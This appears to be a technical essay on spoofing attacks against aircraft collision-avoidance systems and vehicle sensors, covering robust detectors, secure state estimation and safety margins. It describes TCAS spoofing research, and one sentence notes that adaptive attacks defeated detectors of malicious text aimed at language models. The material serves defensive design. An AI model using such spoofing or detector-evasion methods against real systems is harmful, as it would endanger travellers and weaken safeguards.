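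An attacker can fake an aircraft because collision avoidance systems accept radio messages without authentication. In *Understanding Realistic Attacks on Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems*, Smith, Strohmeier and colleagues (2020) simulated false aircraft against the standard ACAS X code, using 6,000 recorded flight paths. The attacks triggered an alert in 44% of cases, and in 79% when the target flew at lower altitudes. The target deviated by 590 feet on average. Two aircraft with the usual vertical separation of 1,000 feet would still be 410 feet apart after such a deviation, and the attacker can't steer the target precisely. The attacks therefore reduce the safety margin more than they provide a direct way to cause a collision.

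*On a Collision Course* (Longo, Strohmeier and colleagues, 2024) demonstrated the first working attacks on TCAS, the aircraft collision-avoidance system, using a certified aircraft unit in a laboratory. The attacks put false aircraft on the display and triggered instructions to the pilot, with a calculated range of up to 4.2 km. Earlier attempts had failed mainly because TCAS measures distance by timing replies. Each microsecond of extra delay makes an aircraft seem 150 metres further away, so a fake reply sent too slowly makes the false aircraft appear too distant to be a threat.

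On 21 January 2025, the US cybersecurity agency CISA published *Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) II*, an advisory on two flaws in the system. One lets an attacker create false aircraft, which can cause false alarms, and the advisory lists no mitigation for it. The other lets an attacker switch off the system's instructions to the pilot, so the pilot gets none when a threat is real. Airlines can fix the second flaw by moving to ACAS X or installing a newer transponder. CISA judged both flaws unlikely to be exploited outside a laboratory.

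In *Unknown Target*, Longo, Ratto and colleagues later disputed this judgement, arguing from public flight data that an attack on aircraft in flight has already occurred. Three of the four researchers, including Longo, had demonstrated the attacks. The team reproduced the variant that best fitted the data and made an aircraft appear 1.9 km closer than it was. 9colonne's *Possible cyberattacks on airliners* connects the research to 1 March 2025, when ten aircraft landing at Reagan National Airport in Washington received an unusual series of alerts.

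Shepardson's *Secret Service, Navy Counter-Drone Technology Testing Led to Faulty Cockpit Alerts* reports that Senator Ted Cruz instead blamed government tests of counter-drone equipment, which used the same radio band as TCAS and affected at least a dozen flights. The acting head of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) confirmed this account at a Senate hearing, according to FlightGlobal. A letter from House Transportation Committee Democrats adds that the FAA found the Secret Service had operated its equipment outside agreed limits. But the Secret Service denied involvement, according to FLYING's *Secret Service Denies Involvement in False TCAS Alerts*. The FAA's confirmation makes the tests the more likely cause, though the laboratory reproduction of an attack shows that a deliberate one is feasible. In either case, false alerts led some crews to abandon their landings.

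Since a mid-air collision over Überlingen in 2002, pilots have had to follow the collision-avoidance system's instructions unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. That rule supports the proof's assumption that pilots obey, but it also makes a false instruction more effective. Smith and colleagues describe a simulator study in which crews who suspected a malfunction tended to switch the system to warnings only or to standby. An attacker who causes enough false alarms may therefore leave an aircraft without protection against a real intruder.

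### Detectors of unfamiliar inputs

Some systems check their domain with a detector that compares each new input with the training data and raises an alarm if the input looks unfamiliar. A fleet car could use one to notice snow or an unusual road layout. The detector is usually a neural network too, so an attacker can make small changes to an image that cause it to accept a snowy road as familiar or raise an alarm on an ordinary road.

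A certified detector is guaranteed to keep raising its alarm under any change to the input up to a stated size. In *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data*, Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein (2020) trained image classifiers with a provable upper limit on their confidence for every image close to a given unfamiliar one. Randomized smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an input, can provide a similar guarantee if the two possible answers are "familiar" and "unfamiliar".

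This guarantee covers only changes to inputs that the detector already recognizes as unfamiliar. Suppose the detector flags 95% of the unfamiliar scenes in a test and is certified for 60%. An attacker can use a scene from the 5% it misses without altering it. Even a certificate for every scene in the test would leave this gap, because no test can include every unfamiliar scene.

Recent results give little reason to trust detectors without certificates. In 2025, Nasr and colleagues adapted attacks to four detectors for language models, and the attacks mostly succeeded. Those detectors looked for malicious text rather than unfamiliar images, but testing against fixed attacks is no more reliable for images. Methods such as *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing* (2026) have improved certificates, but they don't solve the problem of scenes that a detector misses.

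### How many false sensors a system can tolerate

A system with several sensors can compare them. Shoukry and Tabuada (2013), in *Event-Triggered State Observers for Sparse Sensor Noise/Attacks*, prove exactly when this is enough. They consider a linear system,

x(t + 1) = A·x(t) + B·u(t)

y(t) = C·x(t) + a(t),

where x is the state, u the control input and y the list of sensor readings. The attacker adds a(t), which can be of any size and follow any pattern, but affects at most q sensors, always from the same group. The honest sensors have no noise.

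A system is observable if its sensor readings over time determine its state. By the theorem, one can recover the state despite q corrupted sensors if and only if the system stays observable after any 2q sensors are removed.

The factor of two comes from the attacker's ability to imitate a different state. Suppose two states, x and x′, give the same readings on all but 2q sensors, and those 2q sensors are split into two equal groups. If the true state is x, the attacker can make the first group show the readings of x′. If the true state is x′, the attacker can make the second group show the readings of x. All the sensors show the same readings in both cases, so no method can tell the two states apart. If the system stays observable after any 2q sensors are removed, no such pair of states exists.

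When all the sensors measure the same quantity, one remaining sensor is enough, so the system needs at least 2q + 1 of them. In the table, the true gap behind a fleet car is 30 metres, and every false sensor shows 60 metres.

| Sensors | False sensors | Readings (metres) | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 30, 60 | none |
| 3 | 1 | 30, 30, 60 | 30 |
| 3 | 2 | 30, 60, 60 | 60 (wrong) |
| 5 | 2 | 30, 30, 30, 60, 60 | 30 |

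A disagreement between two sensors shows that something is wrong but not which reading to trust. Three sensors can tolerate one false reading, and five can tolerate two. No arrangement can tolerate false readings from half or more of the sensors.

Real sensors are noisy, so even those that haven't been spoofed rarely agree exactly. The car can then use the median reading. If two of five sensors are spoofed, the median still falls between the lowest and highest readings from the other three. If those three are accurate to within one metre, so is the median, however wrong the spoofed readings are. *Secure State Estimation against Sensor Attacks in the Presence of Noise* (2015) uses the same observability condition to detect harmful attacks in noisy linear systems, and *A Satisfiability Modulo Theory Approach to Secure State Reconstruction* (2015) proves a version for a class of nonlinear systems.

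Sensors that measure different quantities don't count equally. A car can work out its speed from a series of positions, but it can't work out its position from speed alone unless it knows where it started. A car with two position sensors and ten speed sensors therefore can't tolerate even a single sensor that gives false readings, because removing both position sensors leaves its position unknown. Checking the condition can also take a lot of computation. With 20 sensors and q = 5, there are 184,756 sets of ten sensors to remove.

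The value of q is an input to the theorem, and a shared weakness can make it much larger than the designer expected. If an attacker has a 1% chance of corrupting each of three sensors independently, the chance of corrupting two or more is about 0.03%. But if the three are satellite receivers on the same roof, one transmitter can spoof them all, and the chance is 1%. Adding two more receivers doesn't help. Comparing positions with nearby vehicles doesn't help either if the same transmitter reaches them, as one transmitter reached dozens of aircraft over the North Sea.

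Software components can share weaknesses too. Wang and colleagues note in their survey *Towards Safe World Models* that models that both predict the future and choose or score actions can fail in several functions at once, because those functions share data and internal representations. A camera and a lidar whose readings pass through one neural network may therefore count as a single sensor. Designers should count how many separate things an attacker would have to defeat, which is often fewer than the number of sensors.

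### From measurement error to safety margin

Voting can reduce a false reading of any size to a small error, which a control barrier function can then allow for. In the example of the car approaching the end of its map, the barrier function was h = s − v²/(2a), the spare distance after an emergency stop. If the measured distance s can be wrong by up to five metres, the car should subtract five metres from h. At 20 m/s, with braking of 5 m/s², it must then brake fully when the distance reading is 45 metres instead of 40. If its speed reading can also be 1 m/s too low, its true stopping distance may be 44.1 metres, and the total margin grows to 9.1 metres.

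If an attacker adds 30 metres to the distance reading, the car stops 25 metres past the end of the map, despite its five-metre margin. Engineers usually derive such margins from ordinary sensor noise, which doesn't indicate how large an error an attacker can introduce.

Nanayakkara, Ames and Tabuada (2025), in *Safety Under State Uncertainty*, designed a barrier condition that fails more gradually. A false state estimate leads to the wrong control input, so they treat a measurement error as an error d in the input. Their condition adds a term to the usual one:

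ḣ ≥ −α(h) + γ₁y + γ₂y².

Here y measures how strongly the input affects h, and the designer chooses γ₁ and γ₂. The input error can reduce ḣ by at most d·y. If d is at most γ₁, the term γ₁y covers this loss completely, and the original safe set stays invariant. If d is larger, the worst shortfall is

(d − γ₁)²/(4γ₂),

and the system stays in a larger set where h is allowed to fall somewhat below zero. With γ₁ = γ₂ = 1 and α(h) = 0.5h, an input error of 2 lets h fall to −0.5, and an error of 5 lets it fall to −8.

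This controller doesn't need a bound on the measurement error, but calculating how large the set becomes does require one. The larger set may also contain the obstacle the car was supposed to avoid. In general, the proof covers errors only up to a second threshold unless the controller meets a further smoothness condition.

In simulations, Nanayakkara and colleagues gave a robot in a corridor false estimates that made it seem further from the walls than it was. An ordinary barrier function failed with an error of only 0.1, in a corridor that extended one unit to each side. The new condition kept the robot safe up to a larger error. But with γ₁ and γ₂ both set to 2, the robot stayed near the middle when the error was small instead of following its planned path. Very large values of γ₁ and γ₂ can reduce the tolerable error, because the controller then overreacts to small changes in the estimate.

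The condition always has a solution when the actuators have no limits, but the car can brake at no more than 5 m/s². The usual condition already requires full braking at the edge of the safe set, and with γ₁ = 0.5 the new one would require at least 5.5 m/s². The designer therefore has to add distance to the safe set, as in the simpler calculation.

### Which defences help

Authentication lets a receiver check who sent a signal. In July 2025, the EU declared that an authentication service for its Galileo navigation satellites was operational. The service adds cryptographic proof to the satellites' data, so an attacker can't simply forge it. It is free to use, but receivers must support it. It doesn't protect against jamming, and an attacker who rebroadcasts genuine signals with a delay may still shift the position a receiver calculates.

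Authentication would remove the main weakness of TCAS, but aircraft worldwide would have to adopt it together. Longo and colleagues expect TCAS to remain in use for decades, even after ACAS X arrives.

Independent types of sensor protect against more attacks, since a radio transmitter can't affect a wheel sensor. The Conversation's *GPS Jamming Can Be Solved With Existing Satcom Signals* proposes using signals from communication satellites and mobile phone masts for positioning. An attacker would then have to disrupt more signals, though a strong transmitter that covers several bands might still do so.

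Physical consistency checks need little computation and catch clumsy attacks. For example, a car travelling at 25 m/s can reject a position reading that jumps 200 metres in a second. But every check has to tolerate some measurement error, and a patient attacker can stay within that tolerance. If wheel sensors measure distance to within 1%, the car has to accept a discrepancy of ten metres after a kilometre. If that error were sideways, an attacker could use it to shift the car's estimated position by almost three lane widths, so the car also needs to see the lane markings.

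Consistency checks can also help find the attacker. *Unknown Target* proposes to locate the source of false aircraft from the alerts the affected planes broadcast. The median error was 855 metres in simulations of the most plausible attack. That could help the police, though only after pilots have received the false instructions.

**Being able to continue safely without the sensor** is the defence that depends least on guessing the attacker's method. Katola reports that a Finnair flight approaching Kuopio in Finland had to climb again after GPS interference, then changed its runway and direction of approach and landed on time. A fleet car that rejects satellite positions can navigate by its wheel sensors for a while. If it can tolerate an error of five metres and the wheel sensors drift by 1% of the distance travelled, it has 500 metres, or 20 seconds at motorway speed, to find a safe place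 to stop.

That is usually long enough to leave the traffic lane if there is a hard shoulder. But if one transmitter affects a whole stretch of motorway, every fleet car there will look for a place to stop at the same time. The operator should therefore make sure the cars can keep driving slowly on cameras and lidar alone, and that they stop only if those fail too.
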